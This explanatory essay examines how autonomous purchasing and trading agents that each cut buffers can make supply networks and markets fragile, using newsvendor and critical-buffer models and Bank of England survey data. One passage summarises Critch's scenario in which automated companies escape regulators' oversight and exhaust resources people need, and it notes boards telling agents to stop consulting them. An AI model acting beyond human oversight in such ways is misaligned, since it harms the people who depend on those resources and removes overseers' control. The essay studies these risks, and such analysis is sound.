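# Systemic risk from autonomous trading and supply-chain agents that remove slack

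## What slack is, and how many careful agents can weaken a system together

Slack is any capacity that a firm does not normally need but can use to absorb a shock. Examples include spare stock, a second supplier, cash, idle trading capacity and trained staff. Slack costs money every day and is useful only rarely, so firms looking for savings tend to find it first. Companies have begun to hand that search to agents, which are software that decides and acts towards a goal without a person approving each step. In an LLM agent, a large language model makes the decisions. The concern is systemic risk, the risk that a whole market or supply network stops working, rather than one firm losing money. Agents can raise that risk even when each of them does its job.

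Suppose ten pump manufacturers need the same electronic controller. Each buys most of its controllers from plant A, the cheapest, and the rest from one of three more expensive plants, B, C and D. Each manufacturer's purchasing agent has instructions to cut costs while keeping the risk of a stoppage acceptable. Each agent finds that plant A has delivered on time for six years, and that if A failed, the other plants could replace its deliveries within three weeks, during which the manufacturer could use its own stock. The saving outweighs the expected loss, so each agent drops its second supplier. Plants B and C lose their customers and close. Then a fire stops production at plant A for four months, and all ten manufacturers turn to plant D in the same week, but D can supply only two of them.

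The three-week estimate was correct for one manufacturer looking for a replacement, but not for ten looking at once. Examining any single firm's risk more closely would not have revealed the problem. Suppose every plant has a 2% chance of a long stoppage each year, independently of the others. If the ten manufacturers each relied on a different plant, an average of 0.2 manufacturers would stop per year, and the chance of all ten stopping in the same year would be 0.02 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 10<sup>17</sup>. If all ten rely on plant A, the average is still 0.2 per year, but the chance of all ten stopping in the same year is 2%. Each manufacturer's own risk is 2% in both arrangements. Sharing a plant changes only which other manufacturers stop at the same time, and no purchasing agent has a reason to track that.

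A similar thing can happen in a market. Suppose ten funds hold the same corporate bonds, and each keeps some cash because its clients can withdraw their money at short notice. For two years, any one of the funds could have sold £50 million of bonds in a day and lowered the price by only 0.5%. Each fund's agent concludes that it can raise cash whenever it needs to, and because cash earns less than bonds, it cuts the reserve from 8% of the fund to 2%. Then bad news leads clients of all ten funds to withdraw at once, and each agent has to sell £50 million of bonds on the same day. If the price falls in proportion to the amount sold, it falls by 5%, not the 0.5% that each agent expected from days when the other nine funds were not selling.

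Several terms from economics describe what went wrong. A buffer is one measurable piece of slack, such as ten days of stock or the 8% cash reserve. Liquidity is how much a trader can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much, and price impact is the price change that an order causes. An externality is a cost of a decision that falls on others, so the decision-maker ignores it. When one manufacturer drops plant B, the other nine lose part of a fallback that they never paid for. A fund that runs down its cash will have to sell more bonds in a bad week, and every other holder of those bonds will bear part of the price fall.

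Leverage, the ratio of a fund's assets to its owners' capital, makes the market case worse. A fund that holds £100 million of assets, with £20 million of capital and £80 million of borrowing, has a leverage of five. A 4% fall in the value of its assets wipes out 20% of its capital, and it may have to sell assets to satisfy its lenders. Human-run funds already sell in this way. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) cites market intelligence that hedge funds reducing their leverage contributed to a rise in French government bond yields (yields rise when bond prices fall). The spillover to other markets was limited. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee worries that in a severe stress, such selling could amplify price moves and pass losses back to the banks that lend to the funds.

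### How orders move through a supply chain and a market

A supply chain is a series of firms that each buy from the next. Suppose a customer buys a pump from a shop, and the shop's stock falls below its reorder level. The shop orders from a wholesaler, who ships from stock and orders from the manufacturer, who then orders controllers from plant A. Each delivery takes days or weeks, and the stock at each stage covers the wait. A firm in the middle mostly sees its direct customers' orders and little of what people are buying in the shops. Supply chains involve dozens of companies, most of which still run incompatible systems with no shared view of the network, according to the trade publication PYMNTS's *Supply Chains Are Learning to Think and Act on Their Own*.

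When a firm cuts its stock, it also temporarily orders less from its supplier. A wholesaler that lowers its stock from ten days of sales to six makes a one-time cut in its orders equal to four days of sales. The manufacturer cannot tell from the smaller order whether customers are buying less or the wholesaler is holding less stock. If the manufacturer's agent treats the drop as falling demand, it cuts its own stock and orders too, so one firm's cut in stock reduces several buffers along the chain.

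On an electronic exchange, traders post offers to buy or sell a stated quantity at a stated price, and the exchange lists these offers in an order book. Suppose the book for some share holds offers to buy 1,000 shares at £10.00, 1,000 at £9.99 and 1,000 at £9.95. An agent that must immediately sell 2,500 shares uses up the first two offers and half of the third. It receives £9.986 a share on average and leaves the best remaining offer at £9.95, a price impact of 0.5%. If the book had held offers to buy 5,000 shares at £10.00, the same sale would not have moved the price. Many of the offers come from market makers, firms that quote prices to buy and to sell throughout the day and earn the difference. Their spare capacity to buy is slack, and they can withdraw it in a fraction of a second. Bonds more often change hands by negotiation. The seller asks a dealer for a price, and the dealer buys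 the bond with its own money and holds it until another buyer turns up. Slack in that market is the dealers' remaining capacity to hold bonds.

### Why aligning each agent with its owner is not enough

Research on AI safety has concentrated on single systems, and above all on alignment, which here means that an agent pursues what its owner wants. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, catalogues the risks that appear, or become much harder to address, once many systems interact. It sorts failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal, conflict is the same failure among agents with different goals, and collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition, as in a market. The ten purchasing agents belong under conflict, even though they never exchanged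 a message, because the report includes social dilemmas in that category. Dropping the second supplier is a social dilemma because each manufacturer gains from its own cut but all of them lose from the combined cuts.

Hammond and colleagues also name seven risk factors: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that a group has and its members lack) and multi-agent security. Four of these appear in the two examples. No purchasing agent knows that the other nine have left plants B, C and D, which is an information asymmetry. The network effects they list include homogeneity and correlated failures, and agents that use similar data and methods will tend to choose the same plant. Manufacturers face selection pressure because one that keeps paying for a second supplier has higher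 costs than its rivals. The bond sale can start a destabilising feedback loop if falling prices frighten more clients into withdrawing.

The catalogue identifies mechanisms but does not estimate how often they occur. Hammond and colleagues call for new methods to establish how likely and how severe such risks are, and point out that developers still test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact.

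The AI researcher Andrew Critch made an earlier and more dramatic version of the argument in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Critch imagines software that recommends more profitable decisions to managers and then gradually replaces the managers. Companies that decline to use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another, because they negotiate and deliver faster, and they grow into a "production web" that needs nothing from firms outside it. Regulators cannot follow what the web is doing, and the goods are so cheap that nobody can show harm in court. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need but machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out.

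Critch tells the story three times, changing who takes each step. In one version software replaces managers first, in another it replaces engineers first, and in a third the banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, until countries with looser rules attract the business and the stricter ones give way. The ending is the same each time because, Critch argues, competitive pressure drives the process regardless of which company takes which step. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Aligning or switching off one company's system may therefore change little. Critch recommends working on both the preferences of individual agents and the competitive pressure itself, and regards both as arguably necessary.

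A fair objection to this thought experiment is that companies that destroy the water their own shareholders drink do not look aligned with those shareholders, so the fault may be ordinary misalignment. One answer is that competition can erode alignment. A board that wants careful decisions may still tell its software to stop consulting it, because consultation is slow and rival boards have already told theirs to stop. Whether this could lead to extinction is disputable. The loss of slack requires only the early part of the story, in which firms that carry an extra cost lose ground to firms that do not, and a second supplier is such a cost.

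Even if every purchasing agent is perfectly aligned with its manufacturer, two problems remain. The first is that each agent doesn't know what the others are doing. If an agent learned that nine rivals had also moved to plant A, it would realise that plant D could not serve them all, and would value a second supplier more highly for its own owner's sake. Shared information would correct that part of the mistake. The second problem is an externality, which would remain even if the agents were fully informed. Each agent would still count only its own manufacturer's losses and ignore how its decision affects the other nine manufacturers, their customers and the survival of plant B. Its owner may well approve of this. Making the agent more faithful to its owner would not make it count those other losses, so the remedy has to change what the owner pays, what the owner may do, or what the owners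 agree among themselves.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has reached a similar view about finance. It concluded that widespread autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond, even where each system works as intended (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). Earlier in the year, deputy governor Sarah Breeden was concerned that trading agents could amplify volatility by reacting in unison (Constantin, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026), and committee member Jonathan Hall also saw a threat to the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). These warnings are about what could happen, and the committee considers the use of agents in systemically important functions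 to be limited so far.

### How much agents were doing by late 2026

The best figures for finance come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October 2026. It reports the fourth AI survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full survey, which asked detailed questions about agents. A firm could report several kinds of agent, so the shares overlap.

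| What the agents may do | Share of full-survey firms | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 |

The headline figure of 80% includes software that only advises a person and does not act without approval. The figure for agents in the stricter sense is 46%, and most of those agents are not used for trading. The most common types were tools for office productivity and coding. No more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive acts such as executing trades, making payments or approving outcomes for customers. These percentages are based on firms' own reports. They count firms and don't measure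 how much money the agents control, though two very large firms with autonomous agents could matter more to a market than forty small ones.

Some of the largest trading firms, including JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report.

A few days after that report, Bank of New York Mellon (BNY) and Microsoft announced that their AI agents had negotiated a trade in US Treasury bonds, which the companies called the first of its kind. The agents exchanged offers and settled on a price, and people then approved the deal, according to The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade* (2026). Computers have traded Treasuries with one another for years, but the bargaining had been done by human brokers and dealers. Laide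 Majiyagbe, BNY's global head of markets, sees room for agents between human-negotiated and fully electronic trading. For now, the agents' trade is a proof of concept. Three days later, St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, found traders confident that the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships would keep them in work for a while.

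Human approval protects less well against the loss of slack than against a rogue trade. A fund manager who reviews a proposal to cut cash from 8% to 2% sees the same two years of calm prices and the same fund accounts that the software saw. Ten managers can each approve a sensible proposal and together reach the same position as ten autonomous agents, only more slowly. The 80% of firms with decision-support tools therefore still matter to systemic risk, though a person who approves each step can at least ask what other funds are doing.

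Supply-chain software has gone further in placing orders, but the evidence comes from trade commentary and consultancy work and is less systematic than the Bank's survey. *Redesigning Supply Chains for Autonomous AI Agents* (Zhang, 2026), published by the Institute for Supply Management, describes a shift from systems that recommend purchases to systems that trigger replenishment orders, reserve inventory, choose suppliers within predefined limits and in some cases authorise payment. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes agents that already negotiate terms and close deals with suppliers, while companies are still working out how much authority to give them. By contrast, the consultancy BCG reports that most supply-chain deployments are still assistants for human staff or narrow automation, and that only 30% of companies report measurable value from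 AI. These accounts are compatible if a minority of firms have moved ahead and the rest are experimenting.

Zhang's list includes the choice of supplier, the decision that undid the ten pump manufacturers. Predefined limits would not have saved them, because a typical limit restricts an agent to approved suppliers and a maximum sum per order, and an agent can move every order to plant A without breaching either.

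## Work out how much slack each agent will remove

An agent that stays within its limits still has to decide how much stock to hold and how many suppliers to pay. Anyone who knows how much weight its instructions give each kind of loss can usually predict the decision. It depends on what the buffer costs, how often the firm would need it, and what the firm would lose without it, but not on losses to anyone else. Calculating the buffer twice, once with only the firm's losses and once with everyone's, shows how much slack the agent will remove and how much of that slack other firms needed.

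### The newsvendor rule and safety stock

The standard model is the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Let *h* be the cost of having one paper left over and *b* the cost of being one paper short. Suppose the seller has *q* papers and considers buying one more. If demand turns out to be above *q*, the extra paper prevents a shortage and saves *b*. Otherwise it stays on the stand and costs *h*. If *F*(*q*) is the probability that demand is no more than *q*, the extra paper is worth buying as long as

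*b* × (1 − *F*(*q*)) > *h* × *F*(*q*).

As *q* rises, the left side shrinks and the right side grows. The total cost is lowest where the two sides are equal, which gives

*F*(*q*) = *b* / (*b* + *h*).

The seller should therefore stock enough that the chance of meeting all demand equals the shortage cost divided by the sum of the shortage and holding costs. *AIM-Bench* (2025), a test of LLMs as inventory managers, calls this fraction the critical ratio.

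A firm that restocks regularly faces much the same choice with every order. Suppose demand over the period that the stock must cover is normally distributed, with average *μ* and standard deviation *σ* (the typical distance from the average). The best stock is then *μ* + *zσ*, where *z* is the number of standard deviations that gives the required chance of meeting demand. The safety stock, *zσ*, is what the firm holds above the expected demand *μ* to cover uncertainty.

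For example, a wholesaler receives a delivery every week and sells an average of 700 pumps a week, with a standard deviation of 100. A leftover pump costs it £1 a week and a missing one costs it £4. The critical ratio is 4/5, or 80%, for which *z* is 0.84, so the wholesaler holds about 84 pumps of safety stock. If each missing pump also costs the wholesaler's customers £15 because their work stops, the full shortage cost is £19 and the ratio rises to 95%. The best safety stock is then about 164 pumps.

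The wholesaler is short by an average of 11 pumps a week if it stocks 84, and by 2 if it stocks 164. The larger stock would save the wholesaler's customers £136 a week but cost the wholesaler £35 a week more, so an agent that minimises the wholesaler's costs will not choose it.

The same calculation helps answer the objection that much slack is waste. If the wholesaler holds 300 pumps of safety stock today, its agent will remove 216 of them. The first 136 are waste even when the customers' losses are counted, because the best stock is then 164. Removing the other 80 saves the wholesaler money but costs its customers more than the wholesaler saves.

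The wording of instructions matters as much as the costs. An owner who tells the agent to meet all demand in 95% of weeks gets a safety stock of 164 pumps, because that target has the same effect as a shortage cost of £19. The agent has no reason to hold a 165th, so the minimum acceptable level becomes the actual level. If the owner tells the agent to cut inventory but puts no price on shortages, this sets *b* to zero, and the agent will hold as little as its other limits allow.

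### How closely agents follow the formula

LLMs are now very good at this kind of optimisation when given a precisely stated problem. Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, gave four models operations problems in full mathematical form and a tool for running code. On 33 of 34 inventory problems, the strongest model, gpt-5.6-sol, matched or beat the best method in the papers the problems came from, or came within 0.1% of it. Six of these problems involved splitting orders between two suppliers, and the model came within 0.1% of the exact optimum on all of them. An agent built this way will find whatever saving its cost function allows. Baek supplied every cost and probability, but a company's agent has to estimate them.

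Models that place orders by judgement are less predictable. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) had three older models, GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B, play repeated rounds of the newsvendor problem. Like people, the models ordered too little when the profit margin was high and too much when it was low, and GPT-4 deviated from the optimal order by up to 70% more than the human benchmarks. The models also adjusted their orders towards recent demand. Giving them the correct formula did not eliminate the errors. The wholesaler's ratio of 80% is in the high-margin range, so the same bias would take its safety stock below 84. The formula gives a good first estimate for an agent that runs an optimiser, but the estimate for an agent that orders by judgement needs to be checked by replaying the agent's decisions on past demand.

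### What better information can replace

Good forecasts are the strongest argument for holding less stock. Liu and colleagues repeat an industry figure that AI can cut forecasting errors by up to 50%. If the wholesaler achieves the full 50%, *σ* falls from 100 to 50, its safety stock from 84 to 42, and its weekly cost of leftovers and shortages from £140 to £70. Its customers also gain, because the average shortage falls from 11 pumps to between 5 and 6.

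A supplier outage is as likely as before, because knowing more about what customers will buy doesn't make deliveries more reliable. The wholesaler sells an average of 100 pumps a day. If a delivery arrives a day late after a week of average demand, a safety stock of 84 leaves the wholesaler 16 pumps short, while a safety stock of 42 leaves it 58 short.

A fuller version of the formula allows for late deliveries. If delivery times have a standard deviation of *s* days and the firm sells *d* units a day, the standard deviation to use is √(*σ*² + *d*²*s*²). With *s* equal to one day, the wholesaler's safety stock starts at 119 pumps, and halving the forecast error lowers it to 94, a cut of 21% instead of 50%. But an agent that estimates *s* from a long run of punctual deliveries will put it close to zero. A normal distribution also poorly describes delivery times from a plant that delivers on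 time for years and then closes for four months.

In simulations, the simple formula sets safety stock too low even without a disaster. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) models a chain of a factory, an importer, a wholesaler and a retailer. Each unit short costs 1.0 a day and each unit held costs 0.5, so the formula gives a safety stock of 2 units at every stage. A search by simulation found that the cheapest safety stock for the importer, wholesaler and retailer was 4 units, because their own suppliers sometimes ran short.

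Joo and colleagues then tested whether information about supply could replace stock. On day 11, every firm received a warning of a 50% chance that a typhoon would close the importer's port for three days from day 17. Orders took four days to arrive, so firms could respond only by ordering on day 11 or 12 if the goods were to arrive before the port closed. With a conventional ordering rule, the importer gained a little by stocking up slightly. The LLM agents overreacted, ordering up to about four times as many extra units as a conventional chain that stocked up by the expected shortage. The warning raised average costs in the chains run by each of the four models, though the increase was statistically significant for only two. Typhoons are a favourable case for early warning because forecasters can predict them. A factory fire gives no notice, so firms need to have stock or a second source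 in place already.

### The second supplier

Stock can cover an outage of days or weeks. For a longer outage, a firm needs another supplier. Suppose keeping a second supplier costs a firm £3,000 a year, and the main supplier has a 2% chance each year of a long outage. If the outage happens, the second supplier saves the firm £100,000 and its customers £300,000.

The firm's expected saving is 2% of £100,000, or £2,000 a year. That is less than the cost, so its agent drops the supplier. The expected saving for the whole chain is 2% of £400,000, or £8,000 a year, so the supplier is worth keeping. The firm gains £1,000 a year by dropping it, while its customers lose £6,000.

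| Buffer | Agent counts its owner's losses only | Customers' losses count too |
|---|---|---|
| Safety stock, forecast deviation of 100 | 84 pumps | 164 pumps |
| Safety stock, forecast deviation of 50 | 42 pumps | 82 pumps |
| Second supplier costing £3,000 a year | Dropped (expected saving £2,000) | Kept (expected saving £8,000) |

Whether to keep the supplier depends heavily on the estimated outage risk. Keeping it benefits the firm if the yearly risk is above 3%, and benefits the chain if the risk is above 0.75%. Delivery records are rarely enough to distinguish between such risks, because a plant with a 2% yearly risk has an 89% chance of getting through six years without an outage, and even a plant with a 10% risk has a 53% chance. Plant A's six years of punctual deliveries therefore gave the pump manufacturers' agents only weak evidence of safety. An agent that relies on the record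 alone may put the risk near zero and drop a supplier that its own firm needed.

The customers' loss is just as uncertain. In this example, dropping the supplier is right for everyone if the customers would lose less than £50,000, because the total expected saving from keeping it would then be below £3,000. Customers who can buy elsewhere lose less than the value of their missing orders. Calvó López and Golub argue in *Strategies to secure America's supply chains* that whole economies adapt far better than single companies because they have more ways to substitute, citing Germany in 2022. The estimate of the customers' loss should therefore be lower if they can switch sellers, unless those sellers depend on the same plant.

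### Trading limits and market-makers' margins

A trading agent can lose slack without anyone deciding to remove it. Many risk limits depend on recent volatility, the typical size of daily price moves. Suppose a fund has £20 million of capital, and its agent may hold any position whose typical daily gain or loss is at most £1 million, which is 5% of that capital. When prices typically move by 2% a day, the agent can hold up to £50 million of assets. After a few calm months, measured volatility falls to 1% and the limit rises to £100 million. If the agent uses the whole limit, the fund's leverage goes from 2.5 to 5. The reported risk is still £1 million a day, but the same percentage fall in prices would now lose the fund twice as much money.

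The spare borrowing capacity that disappeared was slack, and the fund discovers that it needed that slack when markets worsen. Suppose prices fall by 4% and volatility returns to 2%. The fund then has £96 million of assets and £16 million of capital, so its limit is £40 million and the agent has to sell £56 million of assets. In *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance*, Bouchaud (2024) follows the economist Hyman Minsky in suggesting that growing complacency makes portfolios riskier. A volatility-based limit has the same effect even if nobody becomes complacent, because it lets the fund hold a larger position after a calm period.

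Market makers lose slack through competition. A market maker earns the spread, the gap between its buying and selling prices, but loses money when it trades with someone better informed and the price then moves against it. Bouchaud explains that market making is profitable only if half the spread exceeds the average adverse move, and that competition pushes the spread down towards that break-even point.

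Suppose the average adverse move is 1p a share. A market maker with a spread of 4p earns 2p on each share and keeps 1p after those losses, so it could stay in business if adverse moves nearly doubled. If rivals force the spread down to 2.2p, it keeps only 0.1p, and a 20% increase in adverse moves turns that into a loss of 0.1p. The rare losses are also far bigger than the usual gains. Market makers therefore widen their spreads and offer to trade less as soon as volatility rises. Narrow spreads save other traders money every day, just as lean stock saves a wholesaler money every week, but the capacity to trade shrinks when sellers most need it.

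### When private choices leave too little slack

The customers in the second-supplier example together stand to lose £6,000 a year, and could persuade the firm to keep its second supplier by paying it a little over £1,000. But if there are thirty customers, each has only £200 a year at stake and would prefer the others to pay. They would also need to check that the arrangement worked. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2020) points out that much of what makes supply dependable, such as visiting a supplier's plant or querying an odd instruction, is hard for outsiders to verify. That makes it difficult to write into a contract.

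Their model shows where this leads. Each firm needs several customised inputs and has a few possible suppliers for each. A supply relationship works with a certain probability, which the firm can raise by spending money on it. The firm can produce only if, for every input, it has a working relationship with at least one supplier that can itself produce. It chooses its spending to maximise

(chance of being able to produce) × (profit if it does) − (cost of the relationships).

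This sum leaves out the profits of customers who must stop when the firm stops. A firm with very reliable suppliers can also free-ride on them, spending little because one working relationship per input is probably enough. For a range of costs and productivity levels, firms end up spending so little that a slight worsening of all relationships would make production collapse. The next section explains where that point lies. Elliott and colleagues prove that a planner who cared about total welfare would never choose to leave production this fragile.

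Better foresight does not necessarily help, because firms still reach the same outcome if they all know that the shock will arrive with some small probability. They might all prefer a binding promise to spend more, but each would rather leave the spending to the others. In the model, the danger of sudden collapse disappears if firms can buy from any supplier that is producing, or if only one input needs a special relationship. A maker of simple goods from standard materials is therefore in less danger than a pump manufacturer that needs several custom-made parts.

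*Are Supply Networks Efficiently Resilient?* (Capponi, Du and Stiglitz, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about spare production capacity by a different route. In its model, suppliers choose their capacity before they know demand or costs. They then sell partly through advance orders and partly at the current market price, or spot price. More capacity makes later production cheaper, which lowers the spot price. A planner would add capacity until the last unit cost as much as it saved in production. A private supplier stops sooner because it also counts the revenue it loses when its spot price falls. Underinvestment hurts it less because it can raise its prices when its costs go up.

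This result holds even though every firm in the basic model has rational expectations and no aversion to risk, and there is always enough production to meet demand. Giving each supplier a more capable agent would therefore not close the gap. Capponi and colleagues find that the gap is smaller where suppliers can expand production at short notice, where buyers can easily substitute one input for another, and where more suppliers compete.

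They also list forces that increase capacity. Some firms keep spare capacity to deter new entrants, and large buyers may spread their orders among several suppliers to limit the suppliers' market power. Firms that dislike risk will hold more capacity, although a planner serving such firms would want more as well. Too much capacity is also inefficient, and the planner in the model does not build enough for every contingency. So whether an agent's cut is harmful depends on who would have benefited from the capacity and whether they could have paid for it.

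The two models differ on the effect of the spot market. In Elliott and colleagues' model, there is no danger of sudden collapse if firms can buy from anyone who is producing. Capponi and colleagues find that heavy reliance on spot purchases makes underinvestment worse, because extra capacity lowers the price suppliers get there. Both effects matter when a purchasing agent drops a contracted second supplier and plans to find another when it needs one. The plan works if spare capacity exists then, but firms that plan this way give suppliers less reason to build it.

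### Daily recalculation and competitors who match the savings

A purchasing department that reviews its stock once a year keeps surplus stock for months after its forecasts improve, while an agent that recalculates every day starts removing the surplus the next morning. The annual review is wasteful, but it also leaves unplanned slack. Daily recalculation can also raise stock quickly, which helps a firm that notices a new danger early.

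A supply chain can cut slack faster than it can rebuild it. A firm can reduce its stock by ordering less today, but it can rebuild only as fast as its suppliers can produce, and many other firms may be trying to rebuild in the same week. Closed plants are even harder to reopen. An agent that recalculates each day as if every choice were reversible leaves out the cost of reversing one. In the second-supplier example, dropping the supplier gains the firm an expected £1,000 a year. If finding and approving a replacement later would cost £20,000, a single reversal would use up twenty years of that gain.

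Competition can then remove slack that a firm would have chosen to keep. Suppose a more cautious firm would lose £200,000 in the outage, so its second supplier is worth £4,000 a year to it and costs £3,000. Its rival drops the second supplier and lowers its prices. There is an 82% chance of no outage in the next ten years, in which case the rival has lower costs throughout. The cautious firm may lose its customers or its owners' support before an outage shows that the second supplier was worth keeping. Elliott and colleagues describe a related effect in a version of their model that lets new firms enter. When supply is reliable and profits are high, more firms enter, which lowers profits and makes dependable relationships less worth paying for.

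Bouchaud (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, describes a similar pressure on inventories. Stock is costly, so competition pushes firms to keep trimming it. Crises remain extremely rare until stock is close to the danger point, so firms see few warnings and are tempted to trim further. Bouchaud presents this as a plausible mechanism but admits that there is no "smoking gun" in the data.

Some firms may keep slack because their rivals have given it up. When an outage stops most firms in an industry, those still producing can charge more. In the original second-supplier example, an extra £50,000 of profit during the outage would raise the firm's expected saving to £3,000 a year, just enough to pay for the second supplier. The incentive to keep slack is weak if the second supplier cannot survive on one or two customers. It also depends on goods being scarce, so a firm gains from having some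 spare capacity but not from having enough to end the shortage.

Competition also affects different kinds of slack differently. Firms pay for second suppliers and dependable relationships out of their profits, so they may cut these when competition thins their margins. But suppliers with market power underinvest in capacity partly because scarcity keeps prices up, and in the model of Capponi and colleagues, more competition reduces this underinvestment. If agents make an industry more competitive, its firms could have fewer backup suppliers while the remaining suppliers build more capacity.

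## Find the stock level below which a supply network collapses

A supply network may absorb several cuts in stock with hardly any change in its deliveries and then fail after one more cut of the same size. The critical buffer level is the amount of slack below which small shocks spread through the whole system instead of dying out. After working out how much slack the agents will remove, an analyst still has to find out whether the remaining slack is above that level.

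### How delays die out or build up

The simplest model of this comes from Moran, Romeijnders and colleagues (2023), in *Timeliness criticality in complex systems*. It follows delays through a long series of tasks. Each task needs deliveries from several earlier tasks and cannot start until the last of them arrives. A buffer, such as a few days of stock, absorbs part of the wait, but something new may then go wrong at the task itself. If *B* is the buffer, then

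delay of a task = max(0, worst incoming delay − *B*) + fresh delay,

where the fresh delay is random and never negative.

Suppose every stage of production has two workshops, X and Y, and each needs parts from both workshops at the stage before. The table gives their delays in days over six stages, first with a four-day buffer and then with a two-day buffer.

| Stage | Fresh delays (X, Y) | Total delays, 4-day buffer (X, Y) | Total delays, 2-day buffer (X, Y) |
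|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 1 | 6, 1 | 6, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 |
| 3 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 7, 4 |
| 4 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 6, 6 |
| 5 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 | 5, 8 |
| 6 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 8, 8 |

With the four-day buffer, two days of the initial six-day delay reach the second stage. Fresh delays of one and two days then make the workshops three and four days late. The buffer absorbs all of this lateness, so the original delay has no effect from the third stage on. With the two-day buffer, four days of the initial delay reach the second stage, and the workshops never catch up. If the same six pairs of fresh delays repeated, both workshops would be 14 days late at stage 12.

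The critical buffer level here is three days, because each workshop waits for the later of two deliveries, and the larger of the two fresh delays averages three days. With a smaller buffer, the delay eventually grows at each stage by the shortfall, on average. A two-day buffer looks adequate to anyone who studies one workshop at a time, because the average fresh delay in the table is two days.

Moran and colleagues study a very large network in which each task depends on *K* others, drawn at random at every step. They assume that fresh delays average one unit of time, say a day, and follow an exponential distribution, in which longer delays are steadily rarer. The critical buffer *B*<sub>c</sub> is then the solution above 1 of

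*B*<sub>c</sub> × e<sup>1 − *B*<sub>c</sub></sup> = 1/*K*.

This gives a critical buffer of 2.7 days for a task with two inputs, 4.0 days for five and 4.9 days for ten. A task that waits for more deliveries needs a larger buffer, because the longest of ten delays is usually longer than the longest of two. In a simulation of 10,000 tasks with five inputs each, the critical buffer was about 3.67 days instead of the calculated 3.99, which Moran and colleagues attribute to the limited size of the network.

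Just above the critical level, delays don't grow without limit, but they come in avalanches. An avalanche is a period in which the average delay across the network exceeds the buffer. In the five-input simulations, halving the buffer's distance to the critical level made the average avalanche about three times as large. Cutting the buffer by the same amount far from the critical level would have little effect. In a simulation with seven inputs and a buffer 0.17% above the critical level, one avalanche lasted 24,582 steps.

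Railways behave similarly, because a train often has to wait for a crew arriving on another. *Critical fragility in socio-technical systems* (Moran, Pijpers and colleagues, 2023) describes a breakdown on the Dutch railways on 3 February 2012. Overnight winter weather caused scattered delays early in the morning, which worsened through the day until staff lost track of the situation and a significant part of the network shut down.

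The evidence for supply chains is weaker. Detailed data on firms' deliveries and stock is hard to obtain, so Moran, Romeijnders and colleagues tested the delay model on records of who met whom in a high school and an office. Both networks had a critical buffer, though it was lower than in artificial networks of similar size. The test shows that an irregular network can have a threshold, but it does not locate one for any industry. The model gives every task the same buffer and restores it in full at each step, whereas a firm that has used up its stock has to buy more.

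### A network of firms with perishable stock

Martin, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks*, model that stock directly. Each firm makes one product and needs *K* different inputs, each from its own supplier. It sells to *K* other firms and to households. No input can replace another, so a firm with plenty of steel and no controllers produces nothing. At every step, the firms follow these rules:

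1. Each firm produces the smallest of three quantities: its target, the amount that its scarcest input allows, and the amount that its workers can make.
2. The firm's productivity, meaning its output per unit of each input, varies at random and independently of other firms. The shock size *σ* is the standard deviation of the logarithm of productivity.
3. The firm orders enough of each input to bring its stock up to *κ* + 1 times what its target requires for one step. With *κ* = 0 it orders only what it needs now, and with *κ* = 1 it orders up to twice that.
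4. A supplier that cannot fill all its orders gives every customer the same fraction of what it ordered.
5. A fraction *ψ* of the remaining stock spoils.
6. Each firm moves its target part of the way towards current demand (less its unsold stock), or towards what its inputs and workers would allow if that is smaller.

In the main simulations, each firm needs six inputs, turns one unit of each into 18 units of its product on average, and loses 10% of its stock to spoilage at each step. Suppose *κ* is 2.6 and a firm plans to make 180 units, which requires 10 units of each input. It orders up to 36 units of each, uses 10, and has about 23 left after spoilage. If trouble at one supplier leaves it with only 5 units of one input, its output falls to 90, although its other stocks would allow more than 400. Its customers then receive less and may run short too. As output falls, firms lower their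 targets, which can turn a temporary shortage into a lasting decline.

Whether the decline stops depends on *κ* and *σ*. A boundary separates a resilient region, with high stock and small shocks, from a fragile region, with low stock and large shocks. For *κ* = 2.6, the boundary is at a *σ* of about 0.78. A very large network keeps producing in the resilient region but almost surely collapses in the fragile one. In the simulations, collapse means that every firm's output falls practically to zero and never recovers. In a small network, or over a very long time, an exceptional run of bad luck can cause a collapse even in the resilient region.

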